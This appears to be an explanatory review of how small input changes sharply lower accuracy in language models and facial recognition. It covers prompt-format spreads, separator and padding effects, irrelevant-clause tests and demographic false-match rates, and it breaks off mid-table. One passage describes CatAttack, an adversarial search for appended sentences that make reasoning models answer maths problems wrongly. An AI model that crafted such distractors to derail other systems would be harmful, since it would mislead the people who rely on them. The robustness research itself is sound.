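# Sharp accuracy losses in language models and facial recognition after small input changes

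## What is a performance cliff, and how do these systems produce an answer?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that continue a piece of text. Facial recognition systems compare photographs of faces to identify people. Developers and buyers judge both largely by test scores, but a small change to the input can reduce accuracy far more than those scores suggest. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompts for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and found that accuracy on the same task changed by up to 76 percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind face searches in the UK's Police National Database. At one setting, when the person searched for was not in the test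 database, the software wrongly reported a match in 0.04% of searches for White people and 5.5% of searches for Black people.

An *incidental change* is a change to an input that should not alter the right answer, such as a different punctuation mark in a prompt or different lighting in a photograph. A *performance cliff* is a loss of accuracy, or a multiplication of errors, far larger than a user would expect from the change. Because the definition depends on what a user would expect, it sets no minimum loss in percentage points, and it excludes deliberate attacks, in which somebody searches for an input that makes the system fail. Sclar and colleagues also exclude such attacks, testing only prompt layouts that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose.

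Their work also gives an exact meaning to the *prompt format*, the layout of a prompt as distinct from what it says. They treat a prompt as a row of fields, each with a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (a colon and a space, for instance) and a slot for the text. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same descriptors in the same arrangement; the separators, spacing, capital letters and style of option labels may differ. The *spread* is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst format on the same task and model. If m(pᵢ, D) is the accuracy with format pᵢ on the dataset D, then

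spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D).

Trying more formats can widen a spread but never narrow it, so a spread from ten formats is a lower bound.

### How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

Much of the evidence on language models comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test items with known answers. One widely used benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has four-option questions on 57 subjects. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes what happens to such a question.

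Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. The model uses this sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn with a little randomness, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The procedure does not separate the question from its layout, so a colon or a line break enters the same calculation as the words.

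The probabilities are not yet an answer. A scoring program has to turn them into one, and Hugging Face compared three such programs for MMLU. The original code, from the University of California, Berkeley, looks at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest. HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford, has the model write its answer as text and checks whether that text is the right letter. The third program, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, worked in early 2023 with the probability of each whole answer, the letter together with the wording after it. It found this by adding logarithms:

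log P(answer) = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Each further token usually lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage unless the program also divides by the number of tokens.

These rules can disagree about the same output. If the most probable next token is "Zygote" but the correct letter ranks highest among the four letters, the Berkeley code awards a point and HELM awards none. Across the whole benchmark, LLaMA-65B, another Meta model, scored 0.637 with HELM, 0.636 with the Berkeley code and 0.488 with EleutherAI's. Falcon-40B scored 0.571, 0.558 and 0.527, so it beat LLaMA-65B only with EleutherAI's code. The three prompts also differed slightly (EleutherAI's lacked the line that names the subject), so the comparison does not show how much of LLaMA-65B's 15-point gap came from the scoring rule alone.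 The models are now old, and EleutherAI's contributors have since brought their code into line with the original. Still, an accuracy figure depends on the model, the prompt format and the scoring program, and a change in any of them can lower it.

Evaluations have recently moved towards written answers. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) requires the model to write the letter of its answer, because many companies' interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, do not provide token probabilities. This is closer to what a chatbot user sees, but it also marks down correct answers given in an unexpected form. A change in the prompt's format can therefore lower a model's score even if the model still favours the same option. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the valid options by probability. When they instead required the output to begin with the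 expected answer, accuracy varied even more between formats.

### How face recognition works

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report on 189 algorithms tested at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps in facial recognition. A detector finds the face in an image. A feature extractor, typically a neural network the developer has trained on photographs with identity labels, converts the face into a list of numbers called the *feature vector*. A comparator compares two feature vectors and returns a *similarity score* for the two faces. If the score reaches the *face-match threshold*, the system reports a possible match.

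The network turns any face into a list of numbers, even a face that was not in its training data. It has no built-in list of people, and recognition consists entirely of comparing one list of numbers with another. Software that estimates sex or age from a single photograph is a different technology, and Grother and colleagues complain that critics have often cited its errors as evidence against face recognition. Each vendor chooses its own scale for similarity scores, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product cannot be compared with 0.8 in another.

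Systems use this comparison in two ways. *One-to-one verification* checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares its user with the stored face of its owner. The error that matters for security here is the false match, and the *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold T:

FMR(T) = (different-person pairs that score T or more) / (all different-person pairs).

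*Identification*, or one-to-many search, compares a *probe image*, the photograph of an unknown face, with a *reference database* of stored, identified faces. When the search runs live on street cameras, operators call this database a *watchlist*. A search is *mated* if the person is in the database and *non-mated* if not. Testers know which searches are mated, so they can measure two error-related rates. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone, since any match is wrong.

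Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so it finds more of the right people but also produces more false matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the TPIR from 91.9% to 99.0% and the FPIR from zero to 2.7%. With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.91% of mated searches, but the FPIR is 100% because such a search always returns candidates. Investigators do search this way and have a human reviewer reject the wrong faces. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these TPIRs, so a TPIR means little without the FPIR at the same threshold.

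The size of the database matters too. In many systems a search is simply a long series of one-to-one comparisons, and for these NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a formula. A non-mated search ends correctly only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. If each does so with probability 1 − FMR, independently of the others, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ,

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Take a false match rate of one in a million, which would be excellent for a phone lock. Against a database of 100,000 faces it gives an FPIR of about 9.5%. At ten in a million the FPIR is about 63%. A significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some of them hold the FPIR steady as the database grows, so for those only a direct test of searches will do.

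### In what sense a person's group is incidental

Head angle, lighting and facial expression are incidental factors. Grother and colleagues call them "nuisance" factors and note that most face recognition research for two decades has tried to make systems insensitive to them. Race, sex and age fit the term less well, because a tester can photograph the same person under different lighting but has to use different people to compare demographic groups.

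In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) ran five commercial face algorithms on images of 333 volunteers. All five gave higher scores to pairs of different people who shared a gender and race than to pairs who differed in both. An iris recognition algorithm, run as a control, showed no such effect. They then used principal component analysis to break the scores down into separate patterns of variation across the volunteers, and found that clustering by gender and race accounted for about 10% of the variation in the face scores on average. When they rebuilt the scores without the clustered patterns, the advantage of same-group pairs shrank, but so did the separation between images of the same person and images of different people.

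So features that vary with a person's group help systems tell people apart. The width of a nose carries some information about whose nose it is, whereas a second space after a colon carries none about the right answer to a question. A person's group is incidental in the sense that it should not affect whether a system identifies that person correctly. But it is not an accident of the input like a stray space, and evidence from Howard and colleagues suggests that developers cannot remove information about it without losing some accuracy.

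### Two ways to measure a loss

Researchers on language models usually measure lost accuracy in percentage points. Wrong answers are common on a hard benchmark, and a change of several points is easy to see. Researchers on face recognition usually divide one error rate by another, because the rates are so small that differences in points would be hard to see. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results, sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.003%. A tenfold increase from there is less than 0.03 percentage points. The table therefore lists how many times higher each algorithm's false match rate is in the worst demographic group than in the best. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC (2024), also includes a measure based on a ratio.

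The choice of measure can determine how bad a result looks. In the police database test, the software correctly returned nobody in 99.96% of non-mated searches for White subjects and in 94.5% of those for Black subjects. The gap of about 5.5 points would look modest in a table of language model scores, but the error rate for Black subjects is nearly 140 times the rate for White subjects. This ratio is more informative for anyone who might be wrongly matched, but it is imprecise because the rate for White subjects is based on very few false matches. That rate's standard error is as large as the rate itself, and one or two more false matches could have halved the ratio. With language models, a large drop in points can correspond to a much smaller ratio of error rates. A model that falls from 60% right to 20% right has lost 40 points, though its errors have only doubled.

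People with a stake in facial recognition choose the measure that suits them. Grother and colleagues reported false positive rates that often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, responds in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that outside Somalia, nearly all of the country-to-country comparisons gave false match rates below 1%. Both statements are accurate, but 1% is the loosest rate that operators typically aim for, according to Grother and colleagues, and the strictest is one in a million. In a search of only 1,000 faces, a false match rate of 1% makes a wrong match almost certain by NIST's formula. An operator would have to raise the threshold well before the database reached that size, which would cause more missed matches.

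## How much does prompt format change a language model's accuracy?

In experiments from 2023, Sclar and colleagues found a median accuracy spread of 7.5 points between prompt formats across their models and tasks. Later papers often repeat their largest gap, 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. Researchers have since tested other kinds of format and much stronger models.

### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst format

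Sclar and colleagues wrote a program, FormatSpread, that takes a task's original prompt format and generates equivalent ones. It uses a small grammar that lists the values each part of the format may take. Descriptors can appear in capitals, in lower case or with an initial capital, and the separator can be a colon, a dash or a line break. Answer options can carry letters, Arabic numerals or Roman numerals, in round or square brackets. To keep the results natural, fields that share a line cannot contain line breaks, and if the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instructions change to match.

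Each prompt contains an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new question, with the same format throughout. The 53 tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. In one task, the model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Here is that task's layout in two formats.

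With colons:

```
passage:[text of the passage]
 answer:
```

With spaces instead:

```
passage [text of the passage]
 answer
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% with the spaces. The lower figure is far below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four categories, so the colons must have biased the model towards particular wrong answers. Both figures come from ranking the valid options by probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the beginning of the written output, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than with the spaces (33.2%).

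Testing hundreds of formats on a whole dataset is expensive, so FormatSpread spends its questions selectively. It treats each format like a slot machine with unknown odds, and describes its current estimate of format i's accuracy by a probability distribution:

θᵢ ~ Beta(α + Sᵢ, β + Nᵢ − Sᵢ).

Nᵢ is the number of questions tried with that format, Sᵢ is the number answered correctly, and α and β encode a starting guess. In each round, the program draws one random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates its distribution. Poor formats soon stop receiving questions, while formats with few results so far have wide distributions and are still tested occasionally. Half the evaluations are used to find the best format and half to find the worst, by choosing the lowest draw each time. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations,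 this method, called Thompson sampling, came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the questions were divided equally among the formats.

The median of 7.5 points comes from only ten random formats per task. Sclar and colleagues estimate that trying twenty would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Even with ten, a fifth of the tasks had spreads of 15 points or more in every LLaMA-2 setting. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, above the often-quoted 76. GPT-3.5, the commercial model in the study, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, although its scores came from the stricter check on written output.

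No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, while chance would give 50%. The figures for the other two pairs of models were 56% and 61%. Developers also could not reliably improve a format in small steps. When Sclar and colleagues made two single changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies came in random order.

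Prompt format can change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% probability that the other model led by at least 2 points with a different format. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one format could have reported either result with confidence.

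### Markup, separators and the order of options

FormatSpread makes small changes to punctuation and layout. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested larger changes in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* They wrote the same prompts in plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), JSON and YAML (two notations that programs use for structured data). They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models on MMLU and on HumanEval, a coding test.

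| Model | MMLU, best format | MMLU, worst format | HumanEval, best format | HumanEval, worst format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (0613) | 59.7% (JSON) | 50.0% (Markdown) | 59.8% (JSON) | 40.2% (plain text) |
| GPT-4-32k (0613) | 81.3% (Markdown) | 77.8% (JSON) | 76.2% (plain text) | 22.0% (JSON) |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 81.2% (Markdown) | 73.9% (JSON) | 86.6% (Markdown) | 82.9% (plain text) |

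He et al. concluded that larger models are less sensitive to format. Their figures mostly support this. Across the seven tests, the median gap between the best and worst format was about 11 points for both versions of GPT-3.5 and about 7 for both versions of GPT-4. But the largest gap in the study, 54 points, was for GPT-4-32k on HumanEval. A developer who had chosen JSON because it worked best for GPT-3.5 would have lost most of GPT-4-32k's ability to write working code.

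A much smaller change can also have a large effect when a prompt contains several solved examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, left the questions and examples alone and varied only the character between one example and the next. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign, the ampersand and the line break. Their results on MMLU were:

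| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could make any of the three smaller models rank first by changing the separator. The separator's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the spreads for the four open models ran from 1.8 to 10.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the spread was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the larger 70B model.

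These spreads probably overstate the risk to an ordinary user. Few people would separate examples with a question mark, and the line break, a common choice, was among the best separators for all three model families. Many benchmark programs also use it, so published scores tend to lie near the top of the range. Users who separate examples with "&" or "#" can't tell from those scores how much accuracy they lose.

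Researchers have also changed the order of the answer options. Moving the correct answer from A to C does not alter the question, but it changes both the position of the correct text and the letter the model has to produce. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied sensitivity to option order, and Zheng and colleagues separated a bias towards particular letters from a bias towards particular positions. Gupta and colleagues give their result in their title, *Changing answer order can decrease MMLU accuracy*. Brittlebench's own experiments do not reorder the options, so its results for newer models do not measure this effect.

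### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the prompts in four ways. *Padding* added five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Word-level changes included typos, split words and extra spaces. The other two kinds of change rephrased the question or added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. To confirm that the word-level changes did not alter the correct answer, they used GPT-5 to check 2,400 altered questions, and it flagged five. Human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

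An ordinary benchmark score does not distinguish a question that a model always gets wrong from one that it gets wrong only in some wordings. Brittlebench separates them by splitting the variance of the results. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and let p̄ be the average of these shares. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of (pᵢ − p̄)² + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

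The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model. The second term measures how often the result for a given question changes between versions, and it is zero if the model gets each question right in every version or wrong in every version. Romanou and colleagues divide the second term by the total to get a *brittleness score*.

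A better model can have a higher brittleness score even if its answers are just as stable, so a high score does not by itself mean that a model changes its answers often. Suppose one model always answers two questions correctly, always fails a third and gets a fourth right in half of its versions. The prompt accounts for 0.0625 of the total variance of 0.234, so the model's score is 27%. If a second model differs only in always answering the third question correctly, the prompt still accounts for 0.0625, but the total variance is 0.109 and the score is 57%.

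The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and for more than 25% in the two commercial ones. It accounted for over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but for less than half on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares to saturation, meaning that many models have now learned the material about equally well, so the prompt is the main source of variation, as in the second example above. They ran each prompt only once, so the prompt's share also includes any random variation between runs. Typos and missing words count toward it too, so only part of it comes from format.

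Adding quotation marks at both ends of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, roughly the score of random guessing. This drop matches the largest average loss in Romanou and colleagues' summary, about 21%. The same change lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27 points when the prompt also contained solved examples. A single change to the prompts also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, and padding with quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the ranking most.

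The commercial models did better with padding but remained sensitive to changes inside the text. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2% on MMLU from typos, but its accuracy across all six benchmarks fell from 78.6% to 72.2% when the program randomly inserted runs of one to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Qwen3-32B lost only 1.5 points to the same change. Adding extra spaces around punctuation marks, a much milder change, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.7 points and Opus 4.5's by only 0.2. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its results might improve with more reasoning.

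Prompt changes can also cause failures on tasks that require exact output. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, models failed almost completely when words in the prompt were altered, because they copied the alterations into their code. A split word in the prompt became a split variable name in the answer, and the program would not run even though its logic was sound.

### Format in long prompts

Most of these benchmarks use short prompts, while commercial applications often send a model dozens of instructions or a very long document. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested both kinds of prompt on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but Eliav has released the code and raw outputs.

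In the first experiment, each model wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words, and a program checked every rule. The rules appeared as Markdown, plain text, continuous prose or a table. Switching between Markdown and plain text usually changed the share of individual rules satisfied by no more than about 2 percentage points. The number of rules mattered far more than their format. Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, in 24% with 40 and in none with 80.

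When 40 rules were written in prose instead of plain text, the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash satisfied fell by 18 points. Eliav read the affected responses and found that many contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. None of the other four models showed a comparable drop, so an average over all five would have hidden this failure.

The second experiment asked for facts from an invented encyclopaedia, which no model could have seen in training. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly in every format. Beyond that length, large gaps appeared. At a nominal 128,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 scored 38% with plain text and 82% to 87% with the other formats. The plain-text version was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens, so length cannot explain the lower score.

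The best format also changed with length. Plain text was Sonnet 5's worst format at 256,000 tokens, with 85% accuracy against 97% for prose, but its best at 512,000, with 87% against 67% for both prose and Markdown. Three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers with Markdown at 512,000 tokens were replies that it had too little information, so much of the gap between Markdown and plain text came from refusing to answer. Each of these percentages is based on only 20 questions, asked three times each. A 20-point gap for Sonnet 5 therefore amounts to about four questions, while the gap for Haiku 4.5 amounts to nearly ten and is harder to attribute to chance.

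### Has the effect shrunk?

These studies used different formats, tasks and scoring rules, so their figures cannot be combined into a trend from 2023 to 2026. Comparisons within one study are safer, so the table compares models using Brittlebench's padding results. It gives each model's average accuracy over the six benchmarks, its loss from the most harmful of the three kinds of padding, and its average loss over all three. The prompts contained no solved examples.

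| Model | Accuracy with the original prompt | Worst loss, in points | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 1.9 | −0.2 (a gain) |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 16.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 21.6 | 9.5 |

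Padding now barely changes the average accuracy of the two commercial models. Llama 3.3 70B also lost less than Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size. Larger models do not always lose less, since Qwen3-8B lost more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B in the worst case. Qwen3-32B still lost 5.4 points, although it was the most accurate model in the table.

This, together with the smaller gaps for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, suggests that the strongest models have become less sensitive to layout on short multiple-choice questions. Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-4o is newer than the models that He and colleagues tested, but it had the widest spread in the separator study. Large losses also persist in code generation, prompts with many rules, and documents near the limit of what a model can handle. Even on multiple-choice questions, a small average loss across several benchmarks can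 include larger losses on some of them. The worst padding lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 4.7 points on MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), compared with 1.9 points across all six benchmarks.

The remaining effect is much larger for the worst format than for the average one. Sclar and colleagues ran 500 formats on each of 30 tasks and found a median standard deviation of about 4 points, so most formats scored fairly close together even when the best and worst were far apart. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Its average over the 30 separators was 69.3%, about 9 points below its best score but 36 above its worst. A developer who sends every request in one fixed format can test that format and avoid the worst results. If users write their own prompts, some will choose bad formats, and the average is a poor estimate of the accuracy they will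 get.

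## Do irrelevant details, typos or dialect change a language model's answers?

The prompts people write differ in more than layout. People include irrelevant details, misspell words, write in dialect or mention facts about themselves. Many of these differences don't affect the right answer, but some do. For example, lower abdominal pain has different likely causes in women and men, so a model that gives them different advice may be correct. A changed answer is evidence of an error only if the right answer stayed the same.

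That condition is hard to guarantee even in school arithmetic, where each question has one numerical answer.

### New names and numbers in familiar problems

GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Its questions have been public since 2021, so some may have been in a model's training data. To test for this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates, replacing the names and numbers with blanks and adding rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test. They gave each of 25 models eight solved examples before every question and required it to work step by step.

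Most models scored lower on the new versions. Gemma2-9b, an open model from Google, fell from 87% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Scores also varied between the 50 versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models match questions to solutions seen in training and are not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

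Only the name changes in this experiment are incidental, because changing a number also changes the arithmetic and the answer. When the researchers changed only the names, the models' average scores stayed much closer to the original ones, and most of the decline came from changing the numbers.

The numbers had also become larger. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of the paper, examines a template about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys in total, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original. Based on a separate test of addition, the critique estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the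 model lost on the whole benchmark, although one template may not represent the other 99. The estimated gap for Llama3-8b was only 0.8 points.

The variation between versions is also about what chance would produce. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/100).

For Gemma2-9b, with p = 0.791, the formula gives 4.1 points. The observed figure was lower, at 3.0 points, probably because all 50 versions share the same templates and so are about equally hard.

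The same uncertainty applies to the original score, which comes from only 100 questions. Gemma2-9b's 87 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79% to 92%, so even a fall of 8 points is borderline. In an ICLR Blogposts analysis that allowed for this, 21 of the 25 models showed no statistically significant change, three did worse and one did better. Two of those four results are also doubtful because the original paper's table may contain copying errors. It lists identical averages and standard deviations on the new questions for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b, and again for those of Llama3-8b, even though the versions scored differently on the original questions. In a later edition of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test but accept that the declines are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

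Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Their statistical model gives every template its own level of difficulty, so it compares each original question with its own variants. Accuracy changed significantly in eight of the 20 models, more than in the earlier critique. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. Once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

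They then rewrote the solved examples in four other ways, two in ordinary language and two as computer code. In five of the eight models, accuracy did not decline significantly with any of these prompts. This could mean that the models had learned patterns tied to the benchmark's usual wording, or that they are sensitive to prompt format. Długosz and colleagues say they cannot rule out the second explanation. The effect of large numbers disappeared when the models wrote code and left the arithmetic to a Python interpreter. New names and numbers therefore did not cause a sharp drop in accuracy for most of these models, and part of the decline that did occur came from arithmetic errors. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

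### One irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect with a second set of questions, GSM-NoOp. They gave each problem an extra statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted five and answered 185.

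The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models. The two o1 models are early *reasoning models*, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
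| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These losses are far too large to be chance, and an analysis in ICLR Blogposts found them significant for every model. The dispute is over whether the models were wrong to use the extra clause. People rarely put a number into a word problem for no reason, so a reader might assume that the writer wanted the small kiwis left out of the total.

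This assumption is more natural in some of the published items than in others. In one, the question is what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The question gives the current prices, which total $291, so o1-preview was plainly wrong to take off 10% and answer $261.90. In another, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini removed the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" could easily be read as an instruction to take the donation into account.

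*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 of the template questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 (12%). For example, it kept a clause offering a discount on orders larger than the one in the question, but rejected one saying that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers, which could well change his total.

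With all 945 clauses, the losses were close to those in the original paper. With the 117 that passed the audit, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current in 2024, so its result suggests that the smaller losses come from the choice of clauses rather than two years of progress. The post instead concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models.

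However, if GPT-5.5 tends to mistake irrelevant details for relevant ones, as the tested models may, its audit will have removed the clauses that expose this error. Claude Opus, used as a second auditor, was less strict and kept 36%. The losses were still indistinguishable from zero, but the two auditors agreed only weakly on which clauses to keep. A sample of 117 questions can rule out a 30-point fall in accuracy but not a fall of two or three points.

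One of the original experiments is also evidence that ambiguity doesn't explain all of the errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved examples, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution didn't use. The examples showed that such details should be ignored, but Llama3-8b did no better with them and Phi-3 did slightly worse. So at least some small models from 2024 seem to have had real difficulty with irrelevant details, though GPT-4o's 30-point loss probably includes errors on many questions that a careful person could also have read differently.

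A cleaner test would build the problem so that nobody has to judge what is relevant. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) does this with a benchmark called GSM-DC, which generates each problem from a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then puts the graph into words. An added quantity is irrelevant if no path in the graph connects it to the answer. The study tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta, on problems of up to 22 operations, and reported that irrelevant quantities led the models to choose wrong steps and made their arithmetic worse.

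### Unrelated sentences and reordered facts

A sentence about an unrelated subject is easier to classify as irrelevant, since no careful reader would use it in a calculation. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, describe CatAttack, a program that searches for short texts that cause errors when added to the end of mathematics problems. One of these texts, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The program searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, but the texts also caused errors in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

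CatAttack shows that a sentence with no possible bearing on a problem can sometimes change a reasoning model's answer. Its results do not measure how often an ordinary stray remark causes an error, because it is a deliberate attack that uses the most harmful texts the program could find. Some of these texts are misleading hints about the answer rather than irrelevant facts. The results are also ratios of error rates, so a doubled error rate may be a loss of only a few percentage points of accuracy. They are compatible with the near-zero losses in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which are averages over clauses that nobody had selected for doing harm.

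The order of the facts in a logic problem is also irrelevant to its solution. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave reasoning models problems with 50 or 100 logical conditions, called clauses, and then shuffled the clauses. Shuffling significantly lowered performance, although the effect was weaker in one arrangement. Because shuffling provably does not change the right answer, the ambiguity objection to GSM-NoOp does not apply here. The study also built 100-clause problems by repeating the same 50 clauses with different names. Noticing the repetition would have halved the work, but these problems were about as hard for the models as ones with 100 different clauses. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition.

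### Long documents, extra instructions and background details

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) tested 13 models on GSM8K questions with four kinds of added text. The first was unrelated material, such as Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, which filled up to 90% of the model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. The second was an odd instruction, such as to put the name of a colour before every adjective. The third was harmless background, such as that a woman who eats omelettes is a fitness enthusiast. The fourth combined the second and third.

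The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models. The averages cover all 13, except that the average for unrelated documents excludes the three Claude models because the documents were too long for the researchers' access to them.

| Model | Unrelated documents | Odd instruction | Background detail | Instruction and detail |
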